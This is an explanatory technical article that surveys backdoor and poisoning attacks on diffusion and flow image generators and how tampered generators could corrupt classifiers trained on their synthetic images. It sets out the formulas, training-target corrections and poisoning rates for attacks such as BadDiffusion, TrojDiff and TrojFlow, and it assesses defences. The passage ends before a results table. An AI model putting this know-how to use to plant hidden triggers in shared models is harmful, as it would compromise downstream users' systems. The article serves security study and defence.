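# Poisoned diffusion models and the risk to models trained on their output

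## How does a diffusion model produce training data, and where can it be tampered with?

A diffusion model is a generative model, meaning it learns from a collection of examples, usually images, and produces new ones that resemble them. Training adds random noise to the images and fits a neural network to estimate that noise. To make a new image, the trained model starts from noise alone and removes it a little at a time. Stable Diffusion, a family of text-to-image models that anyone can download, works this way.

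Researchers now train image classifiers on generated images of birds, tumours or road signs in place of photographs that are scarce, private or expensive to label. A model that learns wholly or partly from a generator's output is called a downstream model. Data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a model's training data, used to require access to the victim's data set. An attacker who has tampered with a generator no longer needs that access, because victims generate the corrupted images themselves and add them to their own training sets.

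### The noising process and the score network

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the formulation on which most later work builds. Their noising process takes a training image x_0 and degrades it over T steps. At step t it shrinks the previous image by a factor of √(1−β_t) and adds Gaussian noise with variance β_t. The list of values β_1 to β_T is the noise schedule, and the designer fixes it before training starts. Since a sum of Gaussian noises is itself Gaussian, one formula jumps straight from the clean image to any step:

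x_t = √ᾱ_t·x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

Here ε is a new sample of standard Gaussian noise, and ᾱ_t is the product of the factors (1−β) up to step t. The first coefficient sets how much of the original image remains, and the second sets the strength of the noise.

The standard linear schedule has 1,000 steps, with β rising evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. The β values average 0.01005, so they sum to 10.05. For small β, the logarithm of 1−β is close to −β, so ᾱ_T is roughly e to the power −10.05, or about 0.00004, and √ᾱ_T is about 0.006. The picture fades early in the process. Picture and noise have about equal strength (0.72 against 0.69) a quarter of the way through, and the picture is down to 0.28 at the halfway point. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, a 2021 follow-up, reported that the linear schedule destroys information faster than it needs to and proposed a cosine-shaped schedule.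 Different generators therefore use different schedules, and an unusual schedule does not prove tampering.

Even a small remnant of the picture at the last noising step can affect what a diffusion model generates. *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives √ᾱ_T, the picture's weight at that step, as 0.006353 for the linear schedule and 0.068265 for Stable Diffusion's, more than ten times as much. During training, Stable Diffusion's network learned to infer the picture's average brightness from that remnant. Generation starts from noise whose average is always near zero, so versions up to 2.1 produced pictures of medium brightness even for a prompt such as "solid black background". Lin and colleagues rescaled the schedule to end in pure noise and adjusted the training target and sampling procedure to match. After fine-tuning, the model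 produced properly dark and bright images. Although no attack was involved, the case shows that the network can learn a faint regularity in its noisiest inputs, and that a fault in the schedule can affect every image the model makes.

The network in question is the score network, also called the denoiser, written ε_θ. A training step picks an image and a random step t, draws ε, forms x_t with the formula above, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error of its noise estimate:

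L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

Estimating noise sounds like a modest skill. It suffices for generation because of a link to the score, the gradient of the log-probability of a noisy image, which points towards likelier images:

s(x_t, t) = −ε_θ(x_t, t) / √(1−ᾱ_t)

For one known image x_0, the noisy version x_t follows a Gaussian distribution with mean √ᾱ_t·x_0 and variance 1−ᾱ_t. The gradient of its log-density is −(x_t − √ᾱ_t·x_0)/(1−ᾱ_t), and substituting the formula for x_t gives −ε/√(1−ᾱ_t). The network does not receive x_0, so the prediction that minimises squared error is the average of ε over all the training images that could have led to x_t. Averaging the single-image gradients in the same way gives the gradient for the whole distribution of noisy images.

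To generate, the user draws x_T as pure noise and then repeats one update for t = T down to 1:

x_{t−1} = (1/√(1−β_t)) · (x_t − (β_t/√(1−ᾱ_t))·ε_θ(x_t, t)) + σ_t·z

where z is fresh noise, omitted at the last step, and σ_t sets how much of it enters. Faster samplers skip most of the steps, and some leave out z, in which case the starting noise alone determines the result for a given prompt. Stable Diffusion applies the same equations to a compressed code of the image, which a separate decoder expands into pixels at the end.

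The loss does not distinguish a clean training set from a poisoned one. If every stop sign in the training images has a small yellow square, the most likely stop signs are the ones with a square, and an accurate score points towards them.

### Steering the output

To produce training data, a diffusion model has to generate images of a chosen class. The score network therefore takes a conditioning input c, which may be a class label, a text prompt or an edge map, as an extra argument, ε_θ(x_t, t, c). In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) converted the class label into numbers that scale and shift the network's activations. For text, a separate encoder converts the prompt into vectors, and the network takes them in through cross-attention, a mechanism that lets each region of the image draw on the relevant words. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative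 Diffusion Models*, a security survey by Truong, Dang and Le (2024), describes this arrangement. An attacker can alter the text encoder's weights without touching the score network.

Bayes' rule splits the score for a given label y into two parts:

∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t)

(The probability of the label itself does not depend on x_t, so its gradient is zero.) The first part is the unconditional score, which points towards plausible images of any kind. The second is the guidance term, which points towards images that a classifier would label y. The tutorial *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) calls this term the "adversarial gradient", but the name does not imply an attacker.

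Dhariwal and Nichol computed the guidance term with an extra classifier, which they trained on noisy images. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, dispensed with it. They blanked out the label for a random share of training examples, so that one network learned to estimate noise both with and without a label, and they combined the two estimates at each sampling step:

ε̃ = (1+w)·ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − w·ε_θ(x_t, t)

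With w = 0, the guided estimate is the plain conditional estimate. A larger w moves it past the conditional estimate, further from the unconditional one. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical introduction, describes the result as a blend of two scores that becomes an extrapolation. The Bayesian split is exact only for true scores. Ho and Salimans point out that the difference between two learned estimates need not be the gradient of any classifier.

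Guidance makes generated images clearer but less varied, which matters to anyone using them as training data. Dhariwal and Nichol measured recall, roughly the share of real images that resemble something the generator can produce, for a class-conditional model on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Recall fell from 0.63 without guidance to 0.52 at a guidance scale of 1 and 0.32 at a scale of 10, while the share of generated images that looked like real ones rose from 0.69 to 0.88. Guidance could in principle also strengthen an attacker's hidden pattern. If the network associates the pattern with only one class, the pattern is part of the difference between the two estimates, and guidance amplifies that difference along with the class's ordinary features, such as a beak or stripes. Lin and colleagues used a setting that multiplies the difference by 7.5.

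An attacker who controls training can intervene in these equations in three places. They can change the noising process by replacing the formula for x_t so that the added noise carries a pattern. They can corrupt what the score network learns by changing the images x_0 and leaving every formula alone. They can also use c to tie hidden behaviour to a word, a label or a control image. A finished model file holds the trained weights and usually the sampling schedule, but no record of the noise or images used in training.

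### From a downloaded generator to a trained classifier

Suppose someone wants a classifier for bird species but has only a few photographs of each. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) divides the usual workflow into fine-tuning the generator, producing samples and using them. Most of the steps described here come from that paper.

The user first downloads a generator. Li and colleagues mainly used Stable Diffusion 1.5, as most recent studies do. It generates common subjects well but often fails on fine-grained categories, such as the Sage Thrasher, a species of bird. The user may therefore fine-tune the model on the available photographs, training either a new pseudo-word for the species or small matrices added to the score network. For familiar classes such as dogs or aeroplanes, fine-tuning on a few pictures can make the output worse,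 because the model may overfit and produce less varied images.

The user then writes the prompts, often from a fixed template such as "a photo of" followed by the class name. Each image can start from pure noise, but most current methods start from a real photograph with some noise added, which keeps the result closer to the original data. A strength setting between 0 and 1 sets how far along the noising process to begin. On the linear schedule worked above, a strength of 0.5 means starting from step 500, where the photograph is scaled by 0.28. The images need no separate labelling because each one takes the class the user requested, so an image requested as a Sage Thrasher enters the data set with that label.

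The user then filters out poor images and combines the rest with the real ones. Li and colleagues found two approaches in the literature. Some methods add the generated images to the real set, and others replace real images with generated ones at random, with a fixed probability, while the classifier trains. The training is otherwise standard. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the same sequence of class captions, filtering and mixing, and note that studies using it assume the generator is trustworthy. In the attack they propose, the user types only normal captions and receives images that match them, so a filter for blurred or wrongly labelled images would probably not reject them.

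The practice is routine in research, but no industry-wide figure has turned up to show how common it is elsewhere. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) describes wide use of synthetic images in classification, but warns that using them indiscriminately can make a classifier worse because of shifts and artefacts. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) covers methods that range from adding a few images per class to learning general visual features from large generated collections, where the difficulty shifts to prompts, filtering and coverage. The best count comes from medicine, where Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues (2026) reviewed 160 studies published between 2020 and September 2025 in *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images in Medical Diagnostic Imaging*. Of these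 studies, 74.4 per cent used generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of generator, though diffusion models became more common in the later years.

The gains are mostly modest. In the medical review, adding synthetic images to real ones was associated with a median relative rise in accuracy of 4.3 per cent over real images alone, while training only on synthetic images generally did worse than training on real ones. The reviewers judged only 60 of the 160 studies to have a low overall risk of bias, so that figure deserves some caution. *ScoreMix* (2025) reports that generated mixtures of classes raised a standard classifier's accuracy on ImageNet from 43.5 to 44.5 per cent. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) notes that diffusion-based augmentation often enlarges a data set ten to thirty times, and finds that augmenting only the 30 to 40 per cent of examples that a network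 is slow to learn works better, with improvements of up to 2.8 per cent. The enlargement matters here as much as the gain, because at ten generated images for every real one, the generator supplies 91 per cent of the classifier's training images.

Purely synthetic training has also improved. In *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation* (2026), classifiers trained only on generated images overtook the real-data baseline once the synthetic set was three times the size of the real one. This required conditioning the generator on rich image features from DINOv2 and DINOv3, two pretrained vision networks. When the generator received only class labels, the classifiers peaked at 68.5 per cent accuracy, well short of the baseline.

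Machines can still tell generated images from photographs. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) used a vision-language model to describe 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, and gave the descriptions as prompts to FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 3.0. A neural network could easily distinguish the results from the originals. A defender who looks only for a difference from photographs will therefore always find one, even if the generator has not been poisoned. *Beyond Real Data* (2025), using a diffusion model trained on the small images of the CIFAR-10 data set, found that mixing in synthetic data helped when the generator was close to the real distribution, but that fidelity varied from class to class. An oddity confined to one class could therefore be an ordinary weakness of the model or the result of an attack.

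### Federated training

Some owners of data, hospitals for instance, cannot pool it. Federated learning lets them train a shared model anyway: each participant, or client, keeps its data and sends only model updates to a central server. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PCDM*, write out one round of the standard method, federated averaging. The server sends the current global model ω_g to the clients. Client i trains it on the local data D_i, which in the simplest case is one step down the gradient of the loss F, with learning rate η:

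ω_i = ω_g − η·∇F(ω_g, D_i)

The server selects B of the clients, averages their models with equal weight to get the next global model, and measures its accuracy on a test set. If B is 10, one malicious client's model makes up a tenth of that round's average. The server does not see D_i, client i's local data, so it has to judge the client by its update. Many defences use robust aggregation, which discards or limits updates that look suspicious. A client may use a diffusion model to generate poisoned local data, and a server may distribute one to clients that have too few examples.

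### What the attacker wants, and how to measure it

Untargeted poisoning aims to lower a model's accuracy in general. Sun and colleagues give randomly flipping training labels as a simple example. Anyone with a clean test set can notice a large drop in accuracy, though not necessarily its cause. A backdoor can be harder to detect because it is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present. A backdoored classifier may have normal accuracy on the same test set if none of the test examples contain the trigger.

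Work on diffusion models uses the word "trigger" for two things. A noise trigger is a pattern in the generator's random starting noise that makes the generator produce what the attacker chose. An image trigger is a pattern in a picture that makes a classifier give the answer the attacker chose. Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPO-Diffusion*, argue that noise triggers pose little practical threat on their own. Published attacks succeed almost every time when the trigger is present, but the starting noise is drawn on the victim's machine, where the attacker cannot reach it. Their attack does not require control over that noise. Lu and colleagues avoid the requirement in another way. Their generator puts an image trigger into its pictures of one target class whenever the user requests that class, with no special noise or wording.

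The attack is a form of clean-label poisoning, in which every image still carries its correct label. Older backdoor attacks on classifiers put a trigger on a picture of one thing and labelled it as another. This attack avoids mislabelling because a user who typed "golf ball" and received a picture of a dog would notice.

The poisoning rate, the share of data that has been tampered with, can differ between the generator's training set and the classifier's. In the basic version of Lu and colleagues' attack, every image of the target class in the generator's training set carries the trigger. With ten equal classes, that is 10 per cent of the set. If the user then trains the classifier on equal numbers of generated and real images, again spread evenly across classes, at most 5 per cent of the classifier's training images carry the trigger.

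Three measures recur in the experiments. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. For a classifier, that usually means the share of triggered pictures from other classes that it assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on inputs without a trigger, which a backdoor attacker wants to keep high. Untargeted poisoning has no trigger, so it is measured by the fall in accuracy.

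The third is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares generated with real images. A fixed recognition network, Inception-V3, converts each image into a list of features, and FID compares the means μ and covariances Σ of those features in the real set (r) and the generated set (g):

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2·(Σ_r·Σ_g)^½)

A lower FID means that the generated images are statistically closer to the reference images. The score depends on the reference set: Ho and colleagues scored 3.17 against the training images of CIFAR-10 and 5.24 against its test images, with the same model. FID can also be insensitive to faults that a person would notice immediately. When Lin and colleagues repaired a Stable Diffusion model that could not generate a black background, its FID improved only from 22.96 to 21.66. A small mark in the images of one class out of many might change FID even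 less, so a low FID is weak evidence that a generator has not been poisoned.

### Who can tamper with what

Truong and colleagues write that attackers can get in through the large image collections that developers gather from open sources, or through the public platforms where anyone can publish a model. Lu and colleagues and Aiken and colleagues both assume the second route, in which an attacker uploads a generator and waits for others to use it. In federated training, the attacker could also be a client or the party that supplies a generator to the other participants. Each case has a different victim, who has different evidence available.

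| Who tampers | What they can change | What the victim can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who uploads a model | The generator's training images, loss, noising process and weights, its text encoder, and the sampling settings that come with it. The victim's prompts, starting noise and real images stay out of reach. | The downloaded weights and settings, every generated image, and the behaviour of the finished classifier. The generator's training data and training history stay hidden. |
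| Someone who contributes training data | Some of the images, captions or labels from which the generator learns. The loss, the schedule and the training code stay out of reach. | The developer of the generator can see the whole training set, the training run and the weights. A later user of the model sees only what any downloader sees. |
| A federated client | Its own local data and, if the attacker also controls the client's software, the update it sends. | The server can see each client's update and the accuracy of the global model on a test set. The client's images stay hidden. |
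| A server or partner that shares a generator | The shared generator, or the synthetic images it sends out. A server also controls how it combines the updates. | Each client can see the generator or the images it received, its own real data, and the global model. The making of the generator and the other clients' data stay hidden. |

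## Can a trigger be written into the noising process?

An attacker who trains a generator before uploading it can write a trigger into the noising process. Most training examples go through the ordinary process. For the rest, the attacker replaces the training image with a picture of their choice and mixes a fixed pattern, the noise trigger, into the Gaussian noise. The score network learns to reverse both processes, so it generates ordinary images from plain starting noise and the attacker's picture from starting noise that contains the pattern.

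The published attacks share one formula for the second process:

x_t = a(t)·x_0 + b(t)·r + c(t)·ε

*A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the noised image at each step as a weighted sum of the attacker's picture x_0, the trigger r and Gaussian noise ε. Each attack has its own set of three weights. The trigger's weight, b(t), starts at zero, when the picture is still clean, and grows as the picture fades. If b(t) stays at zero and the picture and noise have weights √ᾱ_t and √(1−ᾱ_t), the result is the ordinary noising process.

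### The first three attacks

Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, introduced an attack named BadDiffusion. It keeps the ordinary weights on the picture and the noise, and gives the trigger whatever weight the picture has lost:

x_t = √ᾱ_t·x_0 + (1−√ᾱ_t)·r + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

If a pixel is 0 in the attacker's picture and 1 in the trigger, then at a step where ᾱ_t = 0.25, √ᾱ_t is 0.5 and the noisy pixel has a mean of 0.5·0 + 0.5·1 = 0.5. Its standard deviation is √0.75, or about 0.87. Without the trigger, the mean would be 0 and the standard deviation would be the same. The shift is smaller than the noise, so one pixel is weak evidence of the trigger, and the network has to combine evidence from every pixel the trigger covers. At the last step, the mean and standard deviation are both close to 1.

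Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, objected that adding a pattern on top of full-strength noise pushes the input out of its usual range. They shrink the noise to make room for the pattern:

x_t = √ᾱ_t·x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t)·(1−γ)·r + √(1−ᾱ_t)·γ·ε

Their main setting for triggers that cover the whole image is γ = 0.6, which makes the starting noise 40 per cent trigger and 60 per cent noise. The pixel from the last example would then have a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.52.

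Chou, Chen and Ho then generalised their attack in *VillanDiffusion* (2023). The new version takes the picture and noise schedules from the attacker's chosen diffusion model and adds a separate schedule for the trigger. The same method therefore covers several kinds of model and several samplers, including some on which BadDiffusion fails.

### Why the training target gains a multiple of the trigger

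The victim will generate images with an ordinary sampler that contains no reference to r. The attacker therefore has to put the correction for r into the network's output. Subtracting r from both sides of the BadDiffusion formula shows how large the correction must be:

x_t − r = √ᾱ_t·(x_0 − r) + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

This is the ordinary noising formula, applied to the difference between the attacker's picture and the trigger. The ordinary generation step reverses it, as long as the sampler subtracts r before the step and adds it back afterwards:

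x_{t−1} = r + (1/√(1−β_t))·(x_t − r − (β_t/√(1−ᾱ_t))·ε) + σ_t·z

The victim's sampler does neither. It computes (1/√(1−β_t))·(x_t − (β_t/√(1−ᾱ_t))·ε_θ) + σ_t·z. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the network's output gives

ε_θ = ε + k_t·r, with k_t = (1−√(1−β_t))·√(1−ᾱ_t)/β_t

Chou and colleagues derive the same multiple by matching the means of the Gaussian steps. The attacker trains the network to output ε on clean examples, as usual, and ε + k_t·r on poisoned ones. For small β_t, the factor 1−√(1−β_t) is close to β_t/2, so k_t is close to half of √(1−ᾱ_t). At the noisiest steps, the network adds about half the trigger to its noise estimate.

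Generation from r + ε, which is almost exactly what the poisoned noising process produces at step T, then ends at the attacker's picture, x_0. The sampler's running picture is always the difference image plus r, and every update is a correct denoising step for the difference image. The difference image ends at x_0 − r, so adding r gives x_0.

The single-pixel example shows the effect of the extra term. Suppose ε = 0, so that x_t = 0.5, and let β_t = 0.01. Then k_t = 0.434, and the update moves the pixel to 0.4975, slightly closer to the attacker's target of 0. A network that predicted the true noise, 0, would move it to 0.5025, away from the target.

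BadDiffusion's correction fits only one type of sampler. A sampler that adds fresh noise z at every step moves about twice as far along the noise estimate as one that adds none. A deterministic sampler therefore needs roughly twice the multiple of r, about √(1−ᾱ_t), and a network trained with BadDiffusion supplies half of that. *VillanDiffusion* reports results for both corrections with DDIM, a fast sampler that can run without fresh noise. The trigger was a stop sign, the target picture was a hat, and 20 per cent of the generator's training images were poisoned. With BadDiffusion's correction, the mean squared error between the output and the hat was 0.236. An untampered model scores 0.241 on its own sampler, so the backdoor hardly worked. With the correction from *VillanDiffusion*, the error fell to 0.00004. Switching to another sampler can disable a backdoor of this family, but a user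 cannot know which sampler the attacker designed it for.

Chou and colleagues found a simple countermeasure by accident. At each step, a sampler can compute the finished picture implied by the current noise estimate and clip it to the valid pixel range of −1 to 1. Clipping raised the error on triggered noise from 0.00001 to 0.109 in one setting and left FID practically unchanged. They suspected that it weakens the trigger's influence, but left the mechanism for later work. One explanation is that clipping removes most of the correction on which the attack depends. On triggered noise, the implied picture is x_0 plus (1−√ᾱ_t)²/(2√ᾱ_t) times the trigger. At the last step of the linear schedule, where √ᾱ_t is 0.006, the added term is nearly 80 times the trigger, far outside the valid range.

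Chen and colleagues keep the training target as plain ε, even for poisoned examples, and put the terms for the trigger in a special sampler. To set off the backdoor as they describe it, an attacker must control both the sampling code and the starting noise.

### What the first experiments found

Chou and colleagues downloaded a public diffusion model for CIFAR-10, whose pictures measure 32 by 32 pixels, and fine-tuned it for 50 passes over the data. In training, r was an ordinary photograph with the trigger pasted over part of it. In the tests they added only the trigger to the noise. They measured the attack by the mean squared error between the output and the target picture. These are their results for a stop-sign trigger and a picture of a hat:

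| Share of the generator's training images poisoned | FID of images from clean noise | Error on triggered noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (the downloaded model) | 14.83 | 0.241 |
| 5% | 8.32 | 0.080 |
| 10% | 7.57 | 0.0043 |
| 20% | 8.17 | 0.0005 |
| 50% | 7.77 | 0.00001 |

They conclude that a poisoning rate of 5 per cent is enough in most settings, but their results support 10 per cent better. Across ten combinations of trigger and target, the error at 5 per cent ranged from 0.051 to 0.166, which leaves many outputs far from the target. At 10 per cent it was below 0.01 every time. A user who compared FID scores would have preferred the backdoored model to the original. Damage to clean images became obvious only at extreme rates and with some triggers. For one target, FID reached 55 when the trigger was a plain grey box and 90 per cent of the images were poisoned.

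The attack also worked on larger pictures. With a pair of glasses as the trigger and a cat as the target, a poisoning rate of 20 per cent cut the error for a celebrity-face model from 0.385 to 0.003. FID improved from 8.43 to 7.43.

Chen and colleagues compared image quality against a fairer baseline, a model fine-tuned in the same way on clean data. That model's FID on CIFAR-10 was 4.60, and the backdoored models' scores ranged from 4.59 to 4.81. They also showed that the target need not be a single picture. Blending a Hello Kitty image into the noise made one model generate horses, and a separate classifier recognised 90.1 per cent of the results as horses, against 90.0 per cent for real test photographs. With a white square in the corner of the noise instead, the figure was 79.3 per cent. When the target was the handwritten digit 8, which does not occur in CIFAR-10, both triggers succeeded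 more than 99 per cent of the time.

When Chen and colleagues made the trigger fainter by raising γ to 0.9, so that the pattern made up only a tenth of the mixture, the success rate on horses fell to 83.4 per cent. They put this down to the overlap between clean and triggered noise, which makes the two hard for a model to tell apart.

### Fainter triggers and fewer poisoned images

Work since 2025 has tried to hide the pattern anyway. UIBDiffusion (2025) replaces the stop sign with a faint disturbance computed with the help of image classifiers. In *TooBad*, Truong and Le (2026) compute the trigger on the diffusion model itself. Before tampering with the model, they add a candidate pattern to its starting noise and adjust the pattern until the output leans towards the target picture, so the model has less to learn during fine-tuning. They also cap the pattern at 0.15 in any coordinate, where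 the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and leave at least four fifths of the coordinates unchanged.

On CIFAR-10, Truong and Le's attack succeeded 68 per cent of the time with 0.2 per cent of the fine-tuning images poisoned, 93 per cent of the time with 1 per cent poisoned, and 98 per cent with 5 per cent poisoned. The attack from *VillanDiffusion*, which uses a visible stop sign as its trigger, never succeeded with 1 per cent of the images poisoned, but succeeded 38 per cent of the time with 5 per cent poisoned and 96 per cent with 10 per cent poisoned. UIBDiffusion was weaker at those two higher poisoning rates, succeeding 16 and 74 per cent of the time. Truong and Le's attack needed three to five passes over the data to get its results, while the older attacks needed 30 to 50. Its advantage was smaller on an earlier type of score-based model, where a quarter of the images had to be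 poisoned for it to succeed 69 per cent of the time. Three defences based on trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for a pattern that would activate a backdoor, detected none of Truong and Le's standard backdoors.

Truong and Le argue that the low poisoning rate makes the risk realistic rather than theoretical. In their main scenario, however, the attacker does the fine-tuning and publishes only the finished model, so the victim never sees the poisoned images, whether they make up 1 per cent of the set or 30. A low rate still saves the attacker training time and may do less damage to clean output. Secrecy about the images matters more in another case they mention, where an insider at a company would have to hide them from colleagues.

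### Flow models

Many newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3 among them, are flow models. Instead of estimating noise, the network learns a velocity that carries a sample from noise to image along a nearly straight path. Training draws a point on the line between an image x_0 and a noise sample x_1,

x_t = (1−t)·x_0 + t·x_1, with t between 0 and 1,

and teaches the network to output the difference x_1 − x_0. Generation follows the learned velocity backwards from t = 1, normally without fresh noise.

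Qi and Xu (2024), in *TrojFlow*, point out that this makes the attacker's work easier. The attacker only has to replace x_1 with triggered noise and x_0 with the chosen picture. The correction that Chou and colleagues had to derive is unnecessary, because the ordinary target x_1 − x_0 contains the trigger whenever x_1 does. With the Hello Kitty trigger and horses as the target, Qi and Xu reached 76 per cent success after 20,000 training steps and 94 per cent after 40,000. At 20,000 steps, the corresponding attack by Chen and colleagues on a diffusion model had not succeeded once, partly because flow models generally train faster. Qi and Xu's attack raised FID on clean noise from 4.19 to between 4.46 and 4.83.

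They also tried triggers that nobody could detect by inspecting the starting noise. They drew as many as ten ordinary samples of Gaussian noise, kept them fixed, and trained the model to turn each into a particular cartoon character. At first, noise close to a trigger also produced the character or a badly degraded image. Extra training on the surrounding noise restored clean images there, so that only the exact sample activated the backdoor. Clean output became somewhat worse, with the share of generated images that resembled real ones falling from 89 per cent to between 78 and 80 per cent.

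*FlowHijack* (2026) extends backdoors to flow models that control robots. Its trigger is something visible in the camera image, such as an upside-down cup, so the attacker does not have to alter the starting noise.

### What reaches the synthetic data set

In early papers on these backdoors, Chen and colleagues write that a tampered generator could produce data that harms downstream tasks, and Chou and colleagues list biased data sets among the possible threats. Their experiments measured the generated pictures but did not train a downstream model on them. The mechanism gives little reason to expect harm, because the victim draws the starting noise. If none of the draws contains the trigger, the generator produces ordinary images, and the data used to train a classifier won't include the attacker's picture.

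The trigger is very unlikely to appear by chance. The smallest patch that Chou and colleagues tried measures 4 by 4 pixels in three colour channels, or 48 numbers. Suppose the trigger raises each of them by one standard deviation. The average of 48 clean noise values has a standard deviation of 1/√48, or 0.144, so an average of 1 is 6.9 standard deviations above the mean. The chance of a draw that high is about 2 in a trillion, so a user who generated a million images would have about a 2-in-a-million chance of drawing one. For the 14-by-14-pixel patch in the main experiments, the same calculation gives 24 standard deviations and a chance of about 1 in 10^129.

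A network may respond to less than a full match. Triggered averages scatter around 1 just as clean ones scatter around 0, so a network that catches 98 per cent of triggered draws has to respond to any average more than about 4.9 of those standard deviations above 0. Clean noise exceeds that threshold about once in 1.8 million draws. Even this rate may overstate the danger from the smallest patches, which made poor triggers. With a grey one, the error for the hat was 0.233, hardly better than the untampered model's 0.241.

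The faint triggers of 2026 are harder to separate from clean noise. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and Truong and Le allow a shift of at most 0.15 in a fifth of them, about 614. Measured along the direction of the trigger, the total shift is at most 0.15·√614, or 3.7 standard deviations. Clean noise goes that far about once in 10,000 draws. But to catch 98 per cent of triggered draws, the model has to respond from about 1.7 standard deviations upwards, and nearly 5 per cent of clean draws lie beyond that point. No network can do better, because the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that a cut-off along the line between two equal Gaussian clouds is the best possible way to separate them.

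If the reported success rate of 98 per cent is right, about one clean image in twenty should have been the attacker's hat, or about 2,400 copies in a synthetic set of 50,000. Truong and Le warn that a backdoor which fires without its trigger is easy to detect. In their main results, they judge clean output by FID, on which their attack did better than its rivals, but they do not count the hats. A search for duplicates would easily find thousands of near-identical pictures, and these would probably expose the generator before they did much harm to a classifier.

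The protection depends on the victim drawing the starting noise. Qi and Xu assume an attacker who supplies the sampling code with the model and can use that code to alter the noise. A user can prevent this by loading the weights into a trusted sampler. An attacker whose code runs on the victim's machine could also tamper with the finished images directly and would not need a backdoor in the generator.

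Pipelines that start from a photograph are more exposed, because the photograph can carry the trigger even if the victim's own machine generates the random noise. In *Gungnir* (2025), the trigger is the artistic style of the starting image. Chou and colleagues also got their target picture when they had a backdoored model repair a damaged photograph that contained the trigger. The attacker still has to get such a picture into the victim's collection, or choose a trigger that occurs there naturally. A pattern in a photograph is also weakened at the start. At step 500 of the linear schedule, the photograph enters at 0.28 of its strength, whereas BadDiffusion trains the network on a trigger at 0.72.

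An attacker who generates the images and hands over the finished set controls the whole generation process, including the noise. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes such an attack, which adds an image trigger partway through denoising. A malicious federated client has the same control over its own local data, and the PCDM attack by Sun and colleagues uses that control to stretch the noise schedule. The backdoor in TEMPO-Diffusion works from ordinary noise, so it doesn't need this control.

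## Can poisoned images alone corrupt the score network?

An attacker who cannot change the training code may still be able to add images with false captions to a diffusion model's training set. The developer then trains with the ordinary noise schedule and loss, and users draw ordinary starting noise. The poisoned images can change what the model generates from any starting noise when a user asks for the affected class, whereas a backdoor in the noising process takes effect only when the noise contains its trigger.

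### Why an accurate network reproduces the pattern

The noise estimate that minimises the loss is an average over training images, and for a caption c it runs over the images x_i that have that caption:

ε*(x_t, t, c) = Σ_i w_i·(x_t − √ᾱ_t·x_i)/√(1−ᾱ_t)

w_i ∝ exp(−‖x_t − √ᾱ_t·x_i‖² / (2·(1−ᾱ_t)))

The fraction in the first line is the noise that would turn image x_i into x_t. The weights add up to 1 and are largest for the images most likely to have produced the noisy input. An image's weight does not depend on whether it matches its caption.

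Suppose the attacker has marked half of the images captioned "garbage truck", so that one pixel is 1 in those images and 0 in the rest. At a step where ᾱ_t = 0.25, a noisy value of 0.5 gives only a 54% probability that the image is marked, so the best estimate of the clean pixel is 0.54. Near the end of sampling, where ᾱ_t = 0.99, a noisy value of 0.7 leaves almost no doubt that the pixel should be 1. The estimate therefore starts near the average of the two versions and gradually moves towards one of them. This happens sooner when the mark covers many pixels, because the evidence from each pixel adds up.

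A perfect network, sampled in small steps without guidance, would generate marked images exactly as often as they occur under that caption in the training set, but it would generate only copies of training images. Real networks produce new pictures because they smooth over the gaps between examples, and a new picture can combine a mark from one image with a truck from another.

The poisoning rate of the whole set is therefore a poor guide to the damage. If the set has N images, N_t of them genuine members of the target class, and the attacker moves a share p of the set into that class, the poisoned share under the target caption is

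p_t = p·N / (p·N + N_t)

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes. A poisoning rate of 10 per cent adds 5,000 false deer to the 5,000 real ones, so p_t is 50 per cent. At a rate of 1 per cent, p_t is 9.1 per cent. Rare subjects are more exposed. If a set of a million images had 100 photographs of the Sage Thrasher, 100 false ones would make up half of that caption's images but only about 0.01 per cent of the set.

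### What the poisoned generators produced

Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of attacker in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*. Following BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers, they stamped a trigger on pictures from outside a target class and gave them that class's label. The figures below come from the version published in 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

They trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 from scratch and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on two small collections, ImageNette (ten classes from ImageNet) and Caltech15 (fifteen classes of 200 pictures each). The target class was garbage trucks for ImageNette and binoculars for Caltech15, and every caption had the form "A photo of a" followed by the class name. One trigger was a black and white square a tenth of the image's size. The other was a Hello Kitty picture, added to the whole image at a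 fifth of its strength. No genuine picture of the target class had a trigger.

For each fine-tuned model, they generated 1,000 images with the target caption and sorted them with separately trained classifiers. These are the results at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent of the generator's training set:

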